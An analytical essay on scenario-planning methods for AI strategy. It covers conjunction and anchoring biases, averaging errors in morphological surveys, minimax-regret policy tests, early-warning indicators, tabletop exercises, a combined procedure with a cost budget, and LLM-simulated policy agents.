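Arguments about *AI 2027* often confuse the specific story with the family of similar stories it belongs to. The newsletter essay complains that the team went from calling the scenario "roughly our median guess" to calling it something like the 80th percentile of a fast scenario. Both descriptions concern the speed of events, which many different stories could share, and not the chance of a specific detail, such as a particular memo leaking to a particular newspaper. Scenario writers would confuse readers less if they stated which parts of a story they are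 prepared to assign probabilities to.

*Burdensome Details*, an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes the Istanbul result as a warning about futurists. If details make people more confident, he argues, futurists might produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". He also thinks learning to spot the mistake in a direct comparison is only a "band-aid", because stories outside the laboratory don't come with the simpler version next to them. A reader can write the simpler version herself by striking out every detail whose absence wouldn't change her decision, then estimate the probability of what remains. In *AI 2027*, she would probably strike out the leaked memo, but she might keep the theft of the leading model if she works in security.

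### Averaging makes the same mistake in a table

Combinatorial methods can also lead to conjunction errors, even though a table of states has no plot to make it persuasive. A planner who wants to know how likely a configuration is must combine the probabilities of its states, and the obvious shortcut for doing this violates the conjunction rule.

Kilian and colleagues took that shortcut when they averaged the ratings in each pair. Their survey respondents gave a fast takeoff a likelihood of 0.45, and gave 0.74 to failures of AI systems being the dominant risk, so the pair scores

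(0.45 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.595

The chance of both can't exceed 0.45, the chance of a fast takeoff. It also can't be below 0.45 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.19, because the two must overlap at least that much to fit into 100%. If they were independent, it would be 0.45 × 0.74 ≈ 0.33. The average of two unequal numbers is always above the smaller one, so the method gives every pair with unequal ratings a higher probability than its less likely member. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people sometimes average probabilities in their heads, especially when they are given the probabilities of the parts as numbers.

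The error from averaging likelihoods grows with the number of factors. If a configuration combined 14 independent states, each with a likelihood of 0.5, the average would be 0.5, but the true chance of the configuration would be 0.5¹⁴, or one in 16,384.

The ratings also add up to too much. One factor in the survey was the time until highly capable general AI arrives. Its three states are mutually exclusive, and one of them must be true unless such AI never arrives.

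| Time until arrival | Average likelihood | Rescaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 years | 42% | 28% |
| 20–40 years | 66% | 44% |
| Over 40 years | 43% | 28% |
| **Total** | **151%** | **100%** |

The total is close to the 158% in Tetlock's exercise, but the respondents had read no scenarios. They rated each state separately, so nothing prompted them to make the figures add up to 100%. Across the survey, totals average 166% for factors with three states and 202% for factors with four. Respondents seem to have rated most states at around 50%, however many there were. Splitting a state in two would therefore probably have given the pair a higher combined rating than the original, much as unpacking does.

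The ratings can still help rank the states within a factor. To get probabilities for configurations, however, the researchers would have had to ask questions such as how likely a fast takeoff is if AI arrives within 20 years, and multiply the answers. The survey would have been very long, because there are 981 pairs of states.

### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that anchoring helps to explain conjunction errors when one event could cause another. People find it more natural to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely it is that both will happen. The first probability is higher, and people may anchor on it when they estimate the second.

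Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants watched it spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65. Offering payment for accurate answers didn't shrink the gap.

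Anchoring is one of the more dependable findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four showed large effects. The evidence is much weaker when people merely see a number without having to compare their answer with it, and some attempts to repeat those experiments have found no effect.

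Imagining or explaining an event can anchor probability judgements, just as a number can. In an experiment by John Carroll, published in 1978, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election rated his chances higher than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a 1977 study by Lee Ross and his colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something in particular, such as running for office. They judged the event more likely after explaining it, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Scenario writers may be prone to the same effect, since they spend months explaining how hypothetical events could happen.

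Imagining something can also lower its judged probability. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it with concrete symptoms like headaches thought they were more likely to catch it. Others tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as a sense of disorientation, and found this hard. They thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. AI scenarios may have the same effect. A scenario exercise may make a cyberattack that cuts off the electricity seem more likely, because it is easy to picture. A slow loss of human influence over institutions may seem less likely to people who have tried and failed to picture it.

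Language models show anchoring too. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun found that hints containing a number shifted the models' answers, and that telling a model to ignore the hint or reflect on its answer wasn't enough to prevent this. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang and colleagues found the bias in widely used models. The usual remedies didn't remove it, though reasoning before answering reduced it somewhat. Newer models may behave differently, and a planner can easily check the one she uses by asking for the probability of automated AI research by 2030 in several fresh conversations, some beginning with a story set in 2027 and some with a story set in 2045, and comparing the answers.

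### Where each method gets its anchors

The first narrative scenario people read is likely to be their main anchor. If its title includes a year, as *AI 2027* does, they also have a number to anchor on. A reader who moves her forecast for advanced AI from 2027 to 2030 may feel that she has become a sceptic, even if she would have said 2040 without reading the story. Writers also anchor on their own earlier drafts.

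In general morphological analysis, the list of factors and states plays the same role. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who assign probabilities to a list of categories lean towards giving each an equal share, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are divided. If a group divides US–China relations into "rivalry" and "agreement", an expert with no strong view will tend to start from 50% for each. If the group adds a third state for competition without escalation, she will start nearer to a third for each, so her probability of an agreement falls even though nothing in the world has changed.

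In cross-impact balances, experts may anchor on any scores they see before giving their own. If a facilitator hands out a half-finished matrix to save time, the experts' final scores will probably be closer to the supplied ones than if they had scored independently. Zero is a particularly convenient starting value because it needs no explanation. The simulated German energy panel probably had a version of this problem, since its five experts discussed each item before agreeing on a joint score, and whichever expert the model wrote first could have influenced the other four.

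Kokotajlo's "Generate Future" button supplies two kinds of anchor. The first is his own probabilities, which users can load and edit. A user who starts with a 0.3 on the screen will probably end closer to 0.3 than one who starts with an empty box. The second is the result of the random draw. Kokotajlo rolled dice to choose the year in which artificial general intelligence would arrive, then wrote a story in which that year made sense. This closely resembles the wheel-of-fortune experiment, although he skipped the step that makes anchoring so reliable in the laboratory, which is judging whether the true value is higher or lower than the number drawn. But experiments on explanation suggest that explaining how something could happen in 2029 may well have the same effect. A writer can measure the effect by noting her median date before the roll and again after finishing the story.

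### Whether several scenarios make people less sure

People's ranges for uncertain quantities tend to be too narrow. Far fewer than 90% of the true values fall inside their 90% ranges. Consultants recommend scenarios partly to correct this. Schoemaker ran two experiments on people's confidence ranges and concluded in a 1993 paper that scenarios help by setting one bias against another. He argued that the conjunction effect makes unusual futures seem more likely than they are, which counteracts overconfidence about the expected future. If so, the planner gets a better range only because a second error offsets the first, and the two would cancel out only by luck.

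Phadnis and colleagues reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them, Schoemaker's and one by Kuhn and Sniezek, tested confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

Phadnis and his co-authors ran three field experiments, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-range Investment Decisions*, in which working experts judged long-range investments. Using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall, but it did change their opinion of the investment. They viewed it more favourably when it was useful in the scenario they were working with, and less favourably when it wasn't. This result should count for more than the student experiments because the experts were making judgements in their own field. It also means that whoever chooses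 the scenarios can influence the experts' judgement. If a ministry tested an AI policy against four futures in which it works and one in which it fails, its officials would probably favour the policy.

Contrasting scenarios can even make judgements worse. In an experiment on production planning, some participants got past sales figures, and others got the same figures with a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The second group made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions because they focused on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. An AI planner who reads a fast-progress and a slow-progress scenario soon after an impressive model release could easily focus on the fast one and discount the slow one.

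Another possible way to reduce overconfidence is to have people spread their probability over every outcome. Earlier research had suggested that this widens people's ranges and sometimes removes the overconfidence completely. Hu and Simmons (2023) thought that those studies had confounded several things, and tested the method on predictions such as the results of sports games. To their surprise, people who filled in a full distribution usually became more overconfident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. Both results could be right, because Hu and Simmons measured how sure people were of a single prediction, which isn't quite the same as the width of a range.

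### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy for anchoring is to look for reasons why the anchor might be wrong. In a study from 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing either a high or a low price. Their valuations shifted towards the price they heard, but the effect was much weaker when they first had to give reasons against that price. Similarly, before writing down her own date for automated AI research, a scenario reader could list reasons why it might not arrive by the story's date.

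Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained one outcome became less biased towards it after explaining any plausible alternative, not only the opposite outcome. Explaining an implausible alternative didn't help. This is an argument for a scenario set in which a sceptical reader would find at least two stories believable, and against adding an extreme story for contrast. The production experiment suggests that the reader should also have to write a few sentences in favour of each story, so that she can't just pick the one that suits the latest news.

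Writing down estimates before reading a story makes the story's influence visible, though it doesn't prevent that influence. A planner who said 20% before reading and 45% afterwards can ask what she learned. If the story described a mechanism she hadn't known about, some of the increase is justified. If she can't name anything she learned, she should go most of the way back to 20%. Organisers can check for the same influence in a group by randomly choosing half the members to give estimates without seeing the scenarios. Any large difference between the halves would come from the stories.

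The order of the questions also matters. Tversky and Kahneman more than halved the errors in their heart attack problem by having people estimate the broad categories first. An organiser should therefore ask about automated research, then about rivalry given automated research, and finally about the whole scenario. She should also ask for a probability for every outcome, including "something else", and make sure the probabilities add up to 100%, a step missing from Tetlock's exercise and the survey of AI experts.

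Training can teach these habits. Tetlock later helped run a large forecasting tournament in which some volunteers learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios. The scenario training covered key drivers and best and worst cases, and warned against incoherent scenarios and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. According to *Better forecasting*, the volunteers trained for less than an hour a year, and the training was a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement.

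## Using the methods in AI strategy work

AI strategists use scenarios mainly to test policies, choose early-warning indicators, find out why experts disagree, and persuade decision-makers. Combinatorial methods suit policy tests because a policy may fail in a future that nobody would have thought to write a story about. Stories suit indicators and persuasion because they put events in order and show what those events would mean for particular people. Disagreements are easiest to locate in a cross-impact matrix, as long as each expert fills in a copy alone.

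### Testing a policy

Suppose officials can pursue only one of three options. They could develop international verification (ways to check that other countries are keeping an AI agreement), back the leading developer with computing power and contracts, or build defences against misuse, such as better protection for hospitals and power grids. They score each option from 0 to 10 in each of the four CIB-consistent configurations of the four-factor example. The scores here are invented.

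Regret is an option's shortfall from the best option in the same future:

regret = best score in that future − the option's own score

The table gives each score, with the regret in brackets.

| Future | International verification | Backing the leading developer | Defences against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, front-runner, rivalry, open models lag | 6 (1) | 7 (0) | 4 (3) |
| Automation, close race, rivalry, open models match | 3 (5) | 3 (5) | 8 (0) |
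| No automation, front-runner, agreement, open models lag | 8 (0) | 6 (2) | 5 (3) |
| No automation, close race, agreement, open models match | 7 (1) | 2 (6) | 8 (0) |
| **Largest regret** | **5** | **6** | **3** |

A planner who wants to avoid a big mistake can use the minimax regret rule, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is defences. If she had read only a story set in the first future, she would have backed the leading developer and ended up 6 points short in the fourth future.

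Climate researchers use the same rule. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a team built 100 versions of the models that link the economy to the climate, derived candidate policies from them, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. Allowing that any one model could be wrong led the team towards faster emissions cuts.

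Now the officials add a configuration that CIB rejected, which combines automated research, a clear front-runner, a binding agreement and lagging open models. They score verification 9 in this configuration and the other two options 3 each. The largest regret becomes 5 for verification and 6 for backing the developer and for defences, so verification wins.

CIB excluded this future because it lasts only with continued effort, such as verification. By keeping only self-sustaining futures, the officials had excluded the one in which verification was most useful. Any filter that removes futures requiring deliberate action will make the policies that provide that action look worse than they are.

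The five British scenarios from the Government Office for Science have a related gap. They leave out British policy so that departments can add their own and see how it performs. This works for a policy meant to cope with a given future, but the set provides no way to score a policy meant to bring about a different one.

One weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probability, so the fifth future counts fully even if its chance is one in a million. If the officials average the scores over the four original futures, with equal weights, defences get 6.25 and verification 6. Verification has the higher average once the fifth future is given more than a 4% chance. The result can also depend on a single score. If defences scored 5 in the fifth future instead of 3, their largest regret would be 4 and they would win again.

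Adding an option that officials would reject can also change which option the rule selects. For example, a proposed state-run AI project might score 10 in the first of the four original futures and 0 in the rest. Its largest regret is 8, so the officials reject it. But it raises the best score in the first future from 7 to 10, which raises the regret of defences there from 3 to 6. The rule now selects verification, which has a largest regret of 5, although verification's scores haven't changed. Officials should settle the list of serious options before they calculate regrets.

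Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published reasoning of this type. It considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make AI safe. According to Convergence Analysis, it plans the same two kinds of work for all three, developing techniques for making AI systems safer and ways of finding out how safe they are. If safety turns out to be easy, the company can use the second kind to demonstrate it. If safety turns out to be impossible, the company could show other people the failure of its techniques as evidence. The plan is robust along the one factor it covers, the difficulty of safety. Adding a second factor, the race among frontier AI developers, would raise the question of whether competitors would stop when they saw that evidence.

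*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a similar criticism of companies' safety policies in general. It argues that they work well for deciding whether one company should deploy a model, but badly when conditions outside the company change. It recommends Robust Decision Making, in which analysts look for actions that hold up across many futures and ask which trade-offs people will accept.

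Writing a plan out as a story can show officials whether its steps can happen in the right order, which a table of scores can't. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a mistake of this kind that the team found in its own plan while writing the story that followed *AI 2027*. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and also changed what they thought governments should prioritise now.

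Liability law is a second example. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using an AI system it doesn't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Making companies liable for harm may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it has little bearing on that decision. A supporter of liability could fairly answer that she is mainly worried about misuse, and that courts would still matter in that scenario.

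### Choosing early-warning indicators

The British government asks its departments how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would have to measure, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. A good indicator is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose a planner thinks rivalry and agreement equally likely. She expects both governments to restrict what AI researchers publish with 80% probability under rivalry and 20% under agreement. If it happens, her probability of rivalry becomes

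0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Record spending on data centres might have a 90% chance under rivalry and an 85% chance under agreement. Seeing it would raise an analyst's probability of rivalry only from 50% to 51%. People often treat such an event as confirming the story in which they read about it, although it fits the other stories almost as well.

The British scenarios show how hard it can be to find a useful indicator. In both slow scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows only after 2028. In "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", the big jump comes from 2029 onwards. A department that tracked only AI capability would probably learn little before 2028 about which of these futures it was in. It would do better to track the causes in each scenario, such as the geopolitical conflict that disrupts supply chains in "Open Frontier" and the limits on computing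 power, data and current designs that slow progress in "Slow Burn".

Stories with earlier dates are easier to rule out. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI agents struggle with complex tasks and progress flattens by late 2026. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which reached twelve hours in February 2026. This is strong evidence against that timetable, though a plateau could still come later.

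An indicator also has to appear early enough to act on. If a verification programme takes three years, an indicator that appears one year before automation is too late, however reliable it is. A configuration has no dates, so the planner needs a story to estimate how much warning an indicator would give.

*Polyscene* is an attempt to generate such sequences by computer. The user describes the starting situation, the events that can happen and the conditions for each, and a program finds every outcome that a limited number of events can bring about. In one test the team modelled six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Any of the 15 pairs of countries could go to war, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of wars. The program returned eight scenarios, with wars between five of the pairs. The set included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next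 five years. The scenarios from a similar test on shipping routes included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but not the production stops of January 2024. The team built the program after these events, so hindsight could have influenced its design. A user can rerun the program whenever conditions change, which is rarely possible with a workshop.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests that companies build scenarios starting from emergencies, such as a model leak or a test showing that a model understands its own situation unusually well. Staff would work out what could follow from each emergency and prepare a response. If events keep matching one of the scenarios, staff can treat that as a warning. The review also cautions that there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true.

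Indicators work better with a response agreed in advance. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. With no agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

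### Finding out why experts disagree

A cross-impact matrix can show why two experts give different probabilities for a US–China agreement, which the probabilities alone don't. Suppose both experts score the seven influences in the four-factor example and agree on six. On the seventh, one thinks automated research will drive the governments into a race (+2), and the other thinks it will frighten them into a treaty (−2). The first expert's matrix has four consistent configurations and the second's has none. An organiser can compare the matrices, see that the whole difference comes from one score, and look for evidence on how automated research would affect the governments, perhaps from how governments reacted to earlier weapons.

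Some disagreements are only about words. Convergence Analysis notes that answers in a large survey of AI experts varied with the phrasing of the question. The pair-by-pair discussion in general morphological analysis (GMA) is a good way to catch such disagreements.

To get probabilities, organisers can use a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants study the question and write down private estimates. They then discuss their reasons and estimate again in private, and the organiser combines the results. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used IDEA with six professional forecasters and five policy experts to ask whether the American government would lead a project to build advanced AI. They also showed the participants data on comparable past innovations, so that everyone had the same starting point.

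Repeating an exercise with different people helps separate one group's habits from a general problem. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of its "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour sessions that use nine crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of these crises, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, while an American company says it already has it and asks Washington for help. Over six runs, participants kept returning to the government's need for a credible way to check the company's claim. With only one run, this concern could have come up just because an engineer happened to be in the room.

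Role-play is less suited to finding out what experts believe, because someone playing the Treasury secretary may argue well for a position she doesn't hold.

### Persuading decision-makers

*AI 2027* reached readers that a grid of nine factors probably never would. In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the United States would pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Racing China ends in catastrophe in the story, but the race was still his main concern. Readers who share the worries behind the scenario disagreed about whether his answer was a failure or a sign that a pause had become thinkable.

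The AI Futures Project admits that stories have drawbacks as a way of persuading people. A busy official can scan a list of principles far faster than she can read a scenario. She also can't tell which parts the writers are sure of, because stories don't give a probability for each event. The project recommends giving officials a short list of the main ideas along with the scenario.

In a role-play, decision-makers act out the scenario themselves. Avin surveyed ways of exploring AI futures and judged participatory tools such as workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic and draw on data. His survey led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run states and AI companies racing to build very powerful AI.

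Organisers can also build a role-play from the factors in a grid. In the European exercises, the first round involved a developer that the government had funded and could therefore pressure. In the second round, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Changing this one factor removed most of the officials' leverage, and they experienced the effect firsthand.

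The persuasive power of scenarios is also a reason for caution. In field experiments by Phadnis and colleagues, experts liked an investment more after working with a scenario that favoured it. Some exercises are meant from the start to promote a course of action. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a session with 14 senior executives, from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, that was meant to speed up the Army's adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. Such an exercise may be useful, but the Army shouldn't count the participants' enthusiasm afterwards as evidence that the agents work.

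### What the exercises changed

Published accounts of scenario exercises describe who took part in much more detail than what happened next. One of the clearer records is from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which ran a four-hour exercise in June 2024 about an attack involving AI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency and the companies learned whom to contact at each other's organizations in an emergency. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which drew on this exercise and a second one. In Canada, the government's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day of scenarios in spring 2025, which led to *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the think tank CIGI.

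| Exercise | People and time | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Government agencies and technology companies, four hours | New contacts and, later, a playbook |
| Shamir and colleagues, 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | A list of priorities, such as agreed crisis thresholds |
| RAND's "Day After AGI" | 52 two-hour runs, over 1,400 player hours | Public reports on recurring problems |
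| CIGI, 2025 | Participants from government, universities and business, one day | A public report |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 scenarios | More than 70 experts | Departments use the scenarios to test policies |
| AI Futures Project | The authors, while writing | Earlier work on verification in their own plan |

In the foreword to the 2026 British scenarios, the government's chief scientific adviser writes that departments have used the earlier set to stress-test policies, but she names no policy that changed as a result. Some changes may be confidential, and others may be hard to attribute to an exercise because the officials who attend also learn about AI elsewhere, such as from the news. Most of the recorded effects are on the people who took part. A government could easily improve the record by asking each team to write down its plan before the exercise and again a month later.

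### A combined procedure

The methods fail in different ways, so a planner with enough time can use them in sequence. No one appears to have tested the whole sequence, though most of the steps address a problem that researchers have documented.

1. **Independent estimates.** Before anyone sees a scenario, each expert privately writes down probabilities for the main outcomes and a reason for each.
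2. **Factor list.** The experts list factors separately, and a few outsiders add what they think is missing. The group then merges the lists and defines the states, with a middle state wherever two extremes would leave out a likely future.
3. **Screening.** The group removes contradictory pairs of states and records why. Each expert then scores the influences alone, and the organiser uses the CIB results to label unstable configurations, not to delete them.
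4. **Choosing and drawing.** An analyst chooses configurations that together include every permitted pair of states. A program draws a few more at random, using conditional probabilities, and nobody may redraw one for looking odd.
5. **Stories.** A different writer takes each configuration and writes forwards from the present without seeing the other drafts, so that one person's assumptions don't run through the whole set.
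6. **Checking.** Two readers who haven't seen the configuration read the story and note the state of every factor. If their notes don't match the grid, either the writer has drifted or the states don't fit together, in which case the group returns to step 3.
7. **Probabilities.** The experts estimate single factors first, then combinations, and include "something else" so that the total is 100%. They compare the results with their estimates from step 1 and explain any large change.

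Officials can score policies after step 6 and calculate regrets without probabilities. After step 7, they can see whether the winning policy depends on a future that hardly anyone expects. The Centre for Future Generations similarly recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

### Costs, and what language models make cheap

A rough budget for this procedure, with nine yes-or-no factors and nine stories (seven chosen and two random), might look like this.

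| Step | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | 12 experts | 1 | 12 |
| Factor list | 12 experts | 3 | 36 |
| Screening and scoring | 6 experts | 8 | 48 |
| Choosing and drawing | 1 analyst | 8 | 8 |
| Stories | 9 writers | 24 | 216 |
| Checking | 2 readers | 18 | 36 |
| Probabilities | 12 experts | 2 | 24 |
| **Total** | | | **380** |

This comes to about 48 working days, more than half of it spent writing. That is far less work than went into *AI 2027*, which took more than a year, and about a quarter of the player hours in RAND's series. Running a role-play with one group takes little effort, but repeating it takes a lot. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) needed ten sessions and 119 participants for a single scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

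Language models can now do much of the drafting. If a model wrote the first version of each story and the writer spent one day on it instead of three, the total would fall to 236 hours. A model can also list the state of every factor in a finished story, argue against a plan, or fill in a trial matrix, as the simulated German energy panel did. *Polyscene* warns that model-written scenarios read smoothly but are often inconsistent, so the checking step matters more when a model writes the story.

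Models are less reliable as substitutes for the people in a negotiation. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked three models which groups each of 153 AI policies would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. One version covered all 34 types of group, such as chipmakers, in a single request. The other used a separate simulated agent for each type. The single request was more accurate with all three models, and letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own barely helped. A planner who wants predictions should therefore try the single request first, since it is simpler and cheaper. However, the models were old by 2026 standards, and their answers were scored against another language model's reading of expert analyses.

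They also studied why simulated agents accept each other's proposals. Agents took a given action 5.8% of the time without a proposal, 35.5% after a partner argued for it in full, and 40.5% when it was only named as an option. So in a simulated negotiation, whoever writes the list of options may influence the outcome more than the arguments do. The researchers also cite a review of 35 studies that used simulated agents, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they seemed plausible.

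A more basic objection to handing the work to models is that much of the value of a scenario exercise comes from doing it. The AI Futures Project discovered the gap in its plan by writing the story, and a team that had received a finished story from a model might have missed it. CISA's staff got to know the people they would need to call, which they could not have done by reading a 300-page report from simulated participants.

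*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study with policymakers who plan for emergencies, supports the objection in part. Simulations helped the policymakers more as a way to think through a complicated situation together than as forecasts. But they were also dissatisfied with ordinary tabletop exercises, in which one said they were dealing with "a kind of blank human". Models could play the roles that no participant fills, while officials still make the decisions.

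An experiment could measure how much participation matters. Organisers would randomly assign some officials to take part in an exercise and others to spend the same number of hours reading its report, then test both groups on a new crisis scenario a few months later. Until someone runs this experiment, a team that is short of time should cut time from drafting before it cuts time from the arguments over factors and scores, because its members have to work out what they think during those arguments.
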